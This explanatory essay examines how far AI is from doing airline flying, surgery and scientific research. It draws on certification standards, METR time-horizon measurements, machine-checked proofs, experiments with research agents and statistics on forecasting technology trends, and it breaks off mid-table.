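1. Engineers establish how bad a failure would be. The worse the consequences, the more checks the standard demands.
2. They write down what the software must do, such as slowing the descent below 50 feet, and then break this down into detailed requirements, including the formula.
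3. A programmer writes the code and records which requirement each part fulfils. Reviewers can then find requirements that have no code, and code that no requirement calls for.
4. Testers derive their tests from the requirements. With the formula used earlier for the flare, a height of 50 feet must produce a descent of 12 feet per second, and 10 feet must produce 4.
5. They check that the tests have exercised all the code. In the most critical software, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

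This makes mistakes less likely but doesn't measure how many remain. Littlewood and Strigini call it an insufficient substitute for showing a low failure rate. In its favour, airliners have flown with software approved this way for decades, and manufacturers usually change a proven design in small steps. But that record is evidence about new software only if the new software resembles the old.

### Software that learns

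A neural network that finds a runway in a camera picture doesn't fit steps two to five. Engineers can require it to recognise runways, but they can't break that requirement down into rules about pixels, which is why they trained a network. Its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, and engineers can't trace any one of them to a particular requirement. Checking which code the tests ran reveals little, because the program performs almost the same multiplications for every picture, whether the answer is right or wrong.

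EASA (2026) described the same difficulty to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific in September. Developers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully in requirements, and nobody can assess that behaviour separately from the data and the training process. EASA therefore wants developers to define the conditions in which the system will work, show that their data represent those conditions, test the system on new examples and disturbed inputs, and monitor it in service. Specialists call this approach *learning assurance*, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) develops a framework based on it.

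Learning assurance depends on test data, so it needs the arithmetic that DO-178 avoided. A network that makes no mistakes on a million independent pictures could still have an error rate of three in a million. At 30 pictures a second, an aircraft takes a million in about nine hours. A mistake on one picture may do no harm if the network gets the next one right, but successive pictures look alike, so it may repeat the mistake.

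The rules for learned software were still unfinished in 2026. EASA published a proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a draft of its third set of technical guidance in June 2026. A further proposal, to bring the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation, was due during 2026, according to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025). EASA grades AI from Level 0, which analyses information and plays no part in decisions, to Level 3, which can operate with little or no human intervention. An airliner without pilots would be at Level 3. EASA's 2024 guidance was for Levels 1 and 2, where AI assists people or acts under their oversight. EASA expects AI to enter aviation gradually.

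Industry standards have also taken longer than planned. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee's first document, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examines why existing standards don't work reliably for AI. At an FAA meeting in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) said they planned to publish a standard for machine learning in aircraft in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

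A manufacturer can approach the FAA before the standard is ready, because the FAA accepts proposals for other ways of meeting its rules. If there isn't enough data to check the safety analysis of a new kind of system, the FAA's guidance is to add safety margins, which the manufacturer may later relax based on experience in service. For a learned system, the obvious margin is a pilot who can take over. EASA says that AI must not lower safety expectations. The European Cockpit Association goes further and objects to systems whose decisions nobody can follow, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

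### Billions of hours in a simulator

Faster computers could help most with simulation. If 10,000 computers each ran a simulated flight at 100 times normal speed, they would complete three billion hours in about four months. Butler and Finelli assumed testing at normal speed or not much faster when they calculated their enormous waiting times, so growth in compute has removed much of that obstacle. Testers would still need a program that recognises a wrong decision even when it doesn't end in a crash.

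But those hours are flown in a simulator, which may leave out situations that occur in real flight. Suppose it omits one that occurs once in 10 million flight hours, and the machine always crashes in it. The real failure rate is then at least 100 times the target, and more hours in the same simulator won't reveal it. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about testing in general, that results predict reliability in service only if the test cases are statistically like real use.

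Results on a substitute can be badly misleading. The surgical networks of Chen and colleagues did much worse on pig tissue than on a rubber practice pad. Thousands more trials on the pad would have measured their success there very precisely, but would not have revealed this drop.

Flight simulators are far closer to reality than that pad, because engineers know the physics of an aircraft well and can compare the simulator with measured flights. The FAA already accepts simulator tests as evidence of what a particular failure would do. Simulators are also good for finding faults, since engineers can examine a simulated crash and decide whether it could really happen. An absence of crashes is harder to interpret. To use it as evidence of a crash rate as low as one in a billion hours, engineers would have to know that the simulator includes the rare events that matter, at about the right frequency,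 and they have few real examples to check it against.

More compute can make a simulator faster and more realistic, with finer detail in the airflow or the camera image, but it can't supply the frequency of an event that nobody has recorded or thought of. Engineers can sensibly combine simulated hours with real flights and a cautious design. The compute then provides only part of the evidence, and the real flights accumulate no faster than before.

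### Should a machine only have to match people?

People fail more often than once in a billion hours, so the target may seem too strict for a machine that replaces them. Littlewood and Strigini had some sympathy with this view. They gave the example of robotic surgery, where people fail quite often and even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

The rules for airliners treat people and machines differently. The FAA considers it infeasible to quantify crew errors, so the one-in-a-billion limit doesn't apply to a pilot who misjudges a landing. It would apply to a computer that made the same fatal misjudgement, because the computer counts as equipment. Passengers care about the total risk, and a machine that caused half as many accidents as pilots do would save lives even if it far exceeded the limit.

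Matching people is also much easier to demonstrate. If crews had one severe accident per million hours, the rate the British regulator assumed for Concorde, a machine would have to fly only three million hours without one. A thousand aircraft could do that in a year. Airliners are much safer now, and if the rate is ten times lower, the same fleet would need ten years. But a machine only as safe as the crews would have about three severe accidents during the test, and regulators would have to let passengers fly on it before anyone knew the result.

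Keeping pilots aboard makes a long test acceptable but makes its results harder to interpret, because each time a pilot takes over, someone has to judge what the machine would have done otherwise. Interventions are more common than accidents, so they provide evidence sooner, though only about situations that arise during the test. The EASA study of flights with one pilot resting also used human crews as its standard, and its researchers still couldn't find a way to show that these flights were as safe.

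A machine's mistakes can also be more concentrated than people's, which an average failure rate doesn't show. Every copy of a program has the same faults, so an unusual condition that causes one aircraft to fail could cause the whole fleet to fail on the same day.

The evidence is easier to collect for surgery. If surgeons seriously injured one patient in 300 during some operation, a robot that completed 900 in a row without such an injury, on patients as varied and as ill as theirs, would have shown with 95% confidence that its injury rate was lower. A clinical trial of that size is feasible, so the designers of an autonomous surgical robot could collect the evidence within a few years, once they had a robot safe enough to try on the first patient.

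## Doing scientific research

Colleagues can usually check a scientist's result before anyone relies on it, and a wrong result rarely kills anyone. A machine that fails nine times in ten, which no surgeon or airline could use, can therefore still be useful in research as long as someone can tell which attempt succeeded.

Machines did parts of this job before the current kind of AI existed. In 2009 Ross King, then at Aberystwyth University in Wales, and his colleagues described a robot scientist called Adam in the journal *Science*. Adam was a set of laboratory machines run by a program, and it studied baker's yeast. Biologists knew of chemical reactions in yeast without knowing which genes make the enzymes (proteins that speed up reactions) behind them. Adam looked for those genes as follows:

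1. It searched a logical model of yeast's chemistry for reactions with no known gene.
2. It looked up genes that do the same job in other organisms and proposed the yeast genes that most resembled them.
3. It grew yeast strains that lacked a proposed gene, fed them chemicals connected with the reaction, and measured their growth.
4. It compared the results with normal yeast and kept or rejected the hypothesis.

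Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and found support for 12 of the hypotheses. King's team confirmed its conclusions with manual experiments. Adam could go all the way from hypothesis to conclusion on computers of the 2000s because its designers had chosen a narrow question, to which every answer had the form "this gene makes that enzyme". That made the job easier, much as a runway's radio beams make landing easier.

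Most research includes the work that Adam's designers did for it.

| Part of the job | What machines do in late 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Suggest directions, a few of which researchers take up | Decide which ones deserve the time and money |
| Forming hypotheses | Produce plausible ones, often close to an expert's first ideas | Supply most of the important ideas |
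| Running experiments on computers | Write the code, run it and repair it for days | Set the goal and the budget |
| Running experiments in a laboratory | Repeat procedures that people have prepared | Build and adapt the equipment, and deal with surprises |
| Proving theorems | Find long proofs and write them in a form a computer can check | Pick the theorem and steer the search |
| Checking | Verify formal proofs and test programs | Confirm that the proof or test is about the right thing |
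| Judging | List the flaws in a piece of work | Decide which flaws are fatal and whether the result matters |

### Measuring ability by the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of how much of the computer work machines can do. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and a program can score each of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describe the procedure:

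1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The model attempts each task several times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%.

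The curve can be written as *P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For OpenAI's GPT-5, METR first found a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. Those two values make *k* about 0.8. On this curve, GPT-5 would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. That figure is an extrapolation, since METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks. Still, it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to performance in jobs that allow almost no failures.

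A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it works. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. The human times are those of someone new to the project, like a freelance contractor, and an experienced member of staff might need far less.

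METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January using a larger set of tasks. The table gives some of those estimates. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
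| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | not given |

When METR changed the tasks, its measurement of GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 2.3 hours to 3.6, for the same model. In March 2026 METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

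METR's measurements are weakest for long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The technology writer Naam gives that model an 80% horizon of about four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

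### From 16 hours to a working month

METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on where the trend starts. It is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With the old tasks, the estimate since 2024 was 109 days.

A working month is about 167 hours. To reach it from 16 hours, a model's horizon has to grow 10.4-fold, or 3.4 doublings. That takes 10 months if each doubling takes 89 days, and 24 months if each takes seven months. For an 80% success rate, the starting horizon is only four hours, so reaching a month takes 5.4 doublings, or between 16 and 38 months. Reasonable choices of doubling time and success rate therefore give dates more than two years apart.

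METR's next results allow a rough check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about one working week, with the length doubling every 3.6 months. Going from 16 hours to 40 takes 1.3 doublings. Starting from May 2026, task length would have reached 40 hours in September at the fast rate and would reach it in February 2027 at the slow one, so the November result favours the faster rates. This support is weak because the starting value was unreliable and the two measurements used different tasks.

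Being able to do longer tasks is also not the same as being more capable in general. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) interpret the seven-month doubling in task length as AI becoming over three times as capable each year, and extend it to 5,000 times GPT-4's capability by 2030. That 5,000 is a ratio between task lengths. Nobody has shown that a month-long task requires 20 times the ability of a one-day task, and O'Neill and his colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the trend holds for real-world tasks.

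### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the previous ones. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and it is stricter than the checks most research gets.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, and warned that the rest could contain errors. Genewein and colleagues list this batch among the recent results of expensive AI runs. They also list a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, for a fluid pushed by an outside force, and a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed advantage of quantum computers. They describe AI-written refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logical problems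 are, only as candidates. They don't assess any of these results. Those with Lean proofs are likely to be correct, but experts have to check the others by reading them, which is a lot of work when there are hundreds of manuscripts.

The boldest claim came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. It says that the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the primes, is zero only at points on one line, apart from some zeros that mathematicians already understand. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he released the proof as about 175,000 Lean files instead of an ordinary paper.

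According to Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the Lean files had passed formal checks by the next day, including checks with two independent verifiers. Such checks cannot show whether the files state the right theorem. If the files defined the zeros in a way that accidentally left some out, Lean would accept a valid proof of a weaker theorem. Experts have to compare the formal statement with the real one and look for hidden assumptions. Mathematicians had not yet given their verdict. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, waits at least two years after publication before it considers a prize.

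IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work over several months. Alpöge steered the research towards a promising approach. Claude suggested a key setting in one construction, and Alpöge says it "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits to limited mastery of some of the mathematics. If the proof is right, a machine will have done much of the hardest work on a famous problem, and Alpöge will still have to work out how to explain the proof.

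### Why more compute pays off here

Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts. In 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%, and a proof checker can identify the correct proof. Enough compute can therefore make up for a low success rate. This doesn't work for a surgical robot, because each failed attempt injures a patient.

Developers can also use checkable answers to train systems, as they used Go scores to train AlphaGo Zero. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, attributes much of the progress in programming and mathematics to reinforcement learning on such answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

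The training material is also already digital. Models learned to program from code that people had put online, without the special recordings that surgical robots require. A failed attempt at a program wastes only compute.

Progress on these tasks has roughly kept pace with compute, though no such relation is visible for flying or surgery. The training compute of the largest language models has doubled about every five months since 2020, and METR's horizons have doubled every seven months since 2019 and every four since 2023. Each doubling in task length has therefore come with about one doubling in training compute, plus whatever better methods added. But most of the extra compute came from bigger budgets. A fixed budget buys twice as much compute every 2.5 years. If the horizon doubled only that often, the 3.4 doublings needed to reach a working month would take more than eight years.

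### What the AI companies measure

AI companies now publish figures on how well agents do the work of the companies' own researchers. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had achieved an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. It published more detailed figures in November, which the Russian site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

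| Time a person would need | Agents' success in March 2026 | Success in the November report |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rate varied greatly by task. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 72% for answering technical questions, 29% for building environments for training and testing models, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

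Naam argues from such figures that METR's chart is misleading. He calculates that on real work, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's number to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR had warned of a difference in this direction, because its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified and its human times come from newcomers. Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows the field might be up to ten times as fast as a newcomer, which would still leave a three- to fourfold gap.

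He also finds that OpenAI's 80% figure grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the percentages in the table, with three and six hours as typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in the November report. If about seven months separate the two sets of data, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 17. These estimates suggest that agents have become much better at sometimes finishing long tasks but hardly better at reliably finishing short ones. Each curve is fitted to only two percentages, so the estimates are very uncertain, though the 17 minutes is close to Naam's 16.

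OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The percentages understate the progress if staff now delegate harder tasks, but overstate it if staff have learned to choose tasks that agents are good at.

METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on Anthropic's own index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On those figures, the models would have improved at only about 1.2 times the earlier rate without it. People still led the research, and AI mostly assisted them.

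Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, and even if the estimates were accurate, the company's overall gain could be much smaller. Amdahl's rule about computer cores also applies to people. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the work as a whole gets done only 1.8 times as fast.

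The acceleration is open to dispute. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts it but concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump instead of a faster trend. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the gain. METR is confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't settle this because, before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement.

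GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public at "High", its warning level for AI that can improve AI, according to the OpenAI safety documentation that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Two papers that the experts rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents complete research projects. They found two groups of scientists who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public, so an agent couldn't look up the results. An agent wrote its own paper on the central question of each group's paper. A scientist from that group, who had spent months on the same problem, then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

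Kirgis and his colleagues chose this method because ordinary peer review is unreliable. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and mention only those that are accepted.

One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have drifted beyond what it can handle. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and graphics chips for experiments. One paper scored 2 and the other 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both rejections.

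The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable text. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the scientists' own.

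The agents then gave up on good ideas too early. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours because of small, weak experiments, and turned to reporting negative results that those experiments couldn't support. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed one of the papers, called its main conclusion "a huge leap". When automated reviews of their drafts were critical, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Both final papers were over the page limit, which would have disqualified them at NeurIPS.

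Each agent stopped before using half of its budget for model use, even though the rest could have paid for better experiments, so more compute would not have saved these projects. A second attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that a machine had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and his colleagues also point out that nobody knows how much of AI development depends on such open-ended research. If most of it is raising scores on well-defined tests, the agents' weakness matters less. Agents have already beaten experts on such tests, for example at speeding up the training of a small language model.

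### Choosing the problem

The scientists in that experiment gave the agents a worthwhile question. Finding such a question is harder to automate because a researcher may not learn for months or years whether the choice was good. That delay leaves little feedback for a training method that rewards correct answers.

METR's November update included tasks of this kind. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's own staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-led the study of the two papers, said he wasn't surprised.

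OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labour, saying that people came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Specialists in safety and in the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas, though models helped carry them out. Researchers working on the first stage of training had developed some solutions together with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still the better judge of which ideas deserve attention but was not at all sure this would last.

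He has some reason for doubt. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the programs that reviewed the drafts found many of the flaws that the human experts later found. If a program can judge research reliably, developers can use its verdicts as training rewards, and judgment would then improve with compute, as programming has. But the programs buried the fatal flaws among minor ones, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of review. Since both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether that reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

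Spending on agents also leaves less money for experiments. By October the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents' work a day, up from $1,500 in September. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's computing resources for three months to keep the best coding agents. This respondent valued the agents highly, but would have given them up to avoid a much larger loss of computing power.

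### In the laboratory

Faster computers do less to speed up research that depends on physical experiments. The robot scientist Adam could start more than 1,000 yeast experiments a day, but the yeast still needed days to grow. If a biologist spends a fifth of a project on planning and analysis and the rest on growing and measuring cells, a machine that did the planning and analysis instantly would shorten the project by only a fifth. The machine could save more time by choosing better experiments, so that the biologist needs fewer of them.

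The same limit applies to AI systems that propose treatments. Genewein and his colleagues mention one in which many agents propose new uses for existing drugs and these hypotheses compete in a tournament. Such a system can rank thousands of ideas in the time a person takes to read a few papers. The winner is still a hypothesis, and no program can check it as Lean checks a proof. Someone has to test the drug in cells, then in animals and then in patients.

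A laboratory needs more robots, incubators and technicians to run more of these tests at once. Laboratory robots also have trouble when a procedure changes, though less than surgical robots have with unfamiliar tissue. King's team avoided this problem by having Adam repeat one kind of experiment on yeast, in equipment they had built for that purpose.

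## How far a trend line can be trusted

The date a trend line predicts depends on which years the forecaster uses to measure the trend, both for hardware prices and for the length of task that AI models can do. Even a well-measured trend can change after the forecast is made. Researchers estimate how wrong such forecasts usually are by hindcasting, or extending a trend from some past year and comparing the result with what happened.

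### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the price of a technology as a *random walk with drift*. Each year the logarithm of the price changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

*y*(next year) = *y*(this year) + μ + shock

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of the price, μ is the drift, which is negative if the price is falling, and *K* is the technology's volatility, measured as the standard deviation of the shocks. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage raises the price one year, later changes start from the higher price. Forecasters more often fit a straight line to the logarithms and treat a bad year as a temporary departure from it, which makes long forecasts look more reliable than they are.

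To forecast the price τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond average the last *m* yearly changes and continue at that rate. The error has two sources:

1. A new shock arrives every year. The variances (average squared sizes) of independent shocks add up, so τ years contribute τ × *K*².
2. The estimated drift is slightly wrong. An average of *m* changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*. Continuing it for τ years multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ², which gives τ² × *K*²/*m*.

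The sum is the variance of the forecast error:

variance = *K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

With 20 yearly changes to learn from, a forecast ten years ahead has a variance of *K*² × (10 + 100/20), or 15*K*², where *K* is the volatility. The typical error is the square root of that, about 3.9 times the volatility. At 40 years the variance is *K*² × (40 + 1,600/20), or 120*K*², and the typical error is about 11 times the volatility. New shocks account for two thirds of the variance at ten years but only one third at 40 years, and the rest comes from error in the estimated slope. A longer price history reduces only the slope error.

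### Tests on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead, each based on six years of prices. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs, whereas the formula assumes independent shocks. They corrected for this with one extra parameter, which they fitted to the observed errors and kept the same for every technology. The correction raises the typical errors in the example from 3.9 to about 5.2 volatilities and from 11 to about 15.

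The next table shows the corrected formula's results for four of their technologies, again with 20 yearly changes. Dividing the error in the log price by the drift gives how many years early or late a given price arrives.

| Technology | Yearly fall in price | Volatility | Typical error after 10 years | Typical error after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 3.5-fold, or 2.5 years | 36-fold, or 7 years |
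| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | 0.38 | 7-fold, or 4 years | 290-fold, or 13 years |
| Hard disks | 44% | 0.32 | 5-fold, or 3 years | 120-fold, or 8 years |
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | 2-fold, or 8 years | 9-fold, or 22 years |

Over 40 years at this rate, the price of a transistor falls about 500 million-fold, so a 36-fold error in the price shifts the date by only seven years. A large error in the estimate for the brain likewise shifts the date by relatively little. Errors twice as large as those in the table should occur about once in 20 forecasts.

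Forty years is beyond the range of the main tests. Farmer and Lafond found much the same pattern when they included horizons of up to 73 years, but few of their price records are long enough to test such horizons. At the longer horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. They also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because their improvement over the whole record wasn't statistically significant, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the start of those records couldn't have known which technologies to drop, so real forecasts would probably have done worse.

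An earlier paper, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), tested six proposed laws of progress on 62 technologies. The best forecasts came from *Wright's law*, by which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. A generalised Moore's law, by which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, forecast almost as well. A law that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast badly, because its extra parameter fitted chance variation in that data. Computers followed the same kind of curve as other products but improved faster.

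The two leading laws give similar forecasts because production usually grows exponentially too. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) confirmed this for 51 products. The forecasts differ when production stops growing. If making more chips causes their price to fall, a slowdown in spending on AI hardware would also slow the growth in computing power per dollar, and a forecaster who only extends the price curve would miss this. But falling prices may also cause production to grow, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

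### What the formula leaves out

Farmer and Lafond's data include several trends that broke, and these count towards the measured errors, but the error on a broken trend can be much larger than the average over their 53 technologies. A forecaster in 2000 who extended the growth in clock speed since 1981 would have expected a 95-fold increase by 2015, but the actual increase was less than threefold. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are more volatile. With the volatility typical of a technology that improves as fast as clock speeds did, a shortfall this large has a 2 or 3% chance under their formula, so a forecaster who follows dozens of hardware trends should expect one or two such breaks. In this case, chip engineers also knew about the leakage problem, which no formula based on past speeds could take into account.

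A trend can also speed up. On the benchmark scale of Ho and colleagues, the capability of leading models rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Someone who extended the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The evidence for a break is only moderate. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on artificial data that contained none, it falsely detected one 38% of the time.

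The formula also assumes that the right curve has been chosen. Over 40 years, defensible growth rates for computing lead to results that differ by a factor of 1,600, far more than the typical error in extending the transistor curve.

The hardware trend alone can't show when machines will be able to do a particular job. A trend needs a unit that keeps its meaning over time. Farmer and Lafond give the kilowatt-hour as a good example and the television set as a bad one, because sets have improved so much. Operations per second are a fairly good unit, but nobody has a comparable yearly series for how much of a surgeon's work machines can do. Without one, a forecaster can't measure how wrong forecasts about that work usually are.

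### The latest of several dates

A job needs more than hardware, so a simple model gives each requirement its own date:

- *hardware*: enough compute at an acceptable price
- *method*: a way of turning that compute into the skill
- *data*: the examples or feedback that the method learns from
- *proof*: evidence that the machine fails rarely enough
- *permission*: a regulator, hospital or employer that allows it to work without a person in charge

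The machine can take over on the latest of the five dates. Suppose the dates for an operation are 2025 for hardware, 2032 for data, 2035 for the method, 2040 for proof and 2042 for permission. The machine could then take over in 2042, even if the hardware arrived ten years earlier or later. Airliners had the hardware for control and navigation by 1988, so faster chips since then have not brought pilotless flights closer in those two areas.

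In this model, a forecaster who watches only one requirement will usually predict too early a date. If each of the five requirements has an even chance of being met by 2040, with a standard deviation of ten years, and the dates are independent, the chance that all five are met by 2040 is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. That chance reaches 50% only in 2051, when each requirement has an 87% chance of having been met. A forecaster could therefore have the right median date for every requirement and still predict the job 11 years too early.

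One objection is that the dates aren't independent, because progress in compute brings the others forward. Researchers use compute to test new methods, generate training examples in mathematics and programming, and run simulators. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives this view some support. It reports a survey in which AI researchers were asked to imagine that the previous decade had seen only half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed AI the most. But they rated all five inputs as important, and some had probably misunderstood the question, judging by how many answered 0% or 100%.

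AI itself might strengthen the link between hardware and method. In the Google DeepMind report *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) find it plausible that AI systems will automate research and so produce better AI systems, which will automate more research. They assume that capability makes no large jumps as long as compute and research effort grow gradually, but they set no limit on how quickly that growth could happen. If they are right, the method might be developed soon after the hardware.

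The chance of meeting all five by 2040 depends heavily on how closely the dates are linked. It is 3% if the dates are independent, about 17% if half of the variation in each comes from a cause that all five share, and 50% if the five always move together.

The strength of the links depends on the job. In mathematics, compute helps with the method, the data and the proof, and nobody needs permission to publish a theorem. In surgery, a faster computer doesn't make trial patients recover sooner or hospitals release their recordings, though a robot that had already shown it could operate would give hospitals a reason to release them. A link can even work in reverse, because governments may regulate a machine more strictly if it visibly threatens jobs.

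### Ten probabilities multiplied

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached much stronger conclusions by multiplying probabilities. They estimated the chance of "transformative" artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043, and defined it as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten requirements and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

| Requirement | Probability |
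|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| Machines learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 for an hour of human work | 16% |
| Robots become cheap and good | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't stop it | 70% |
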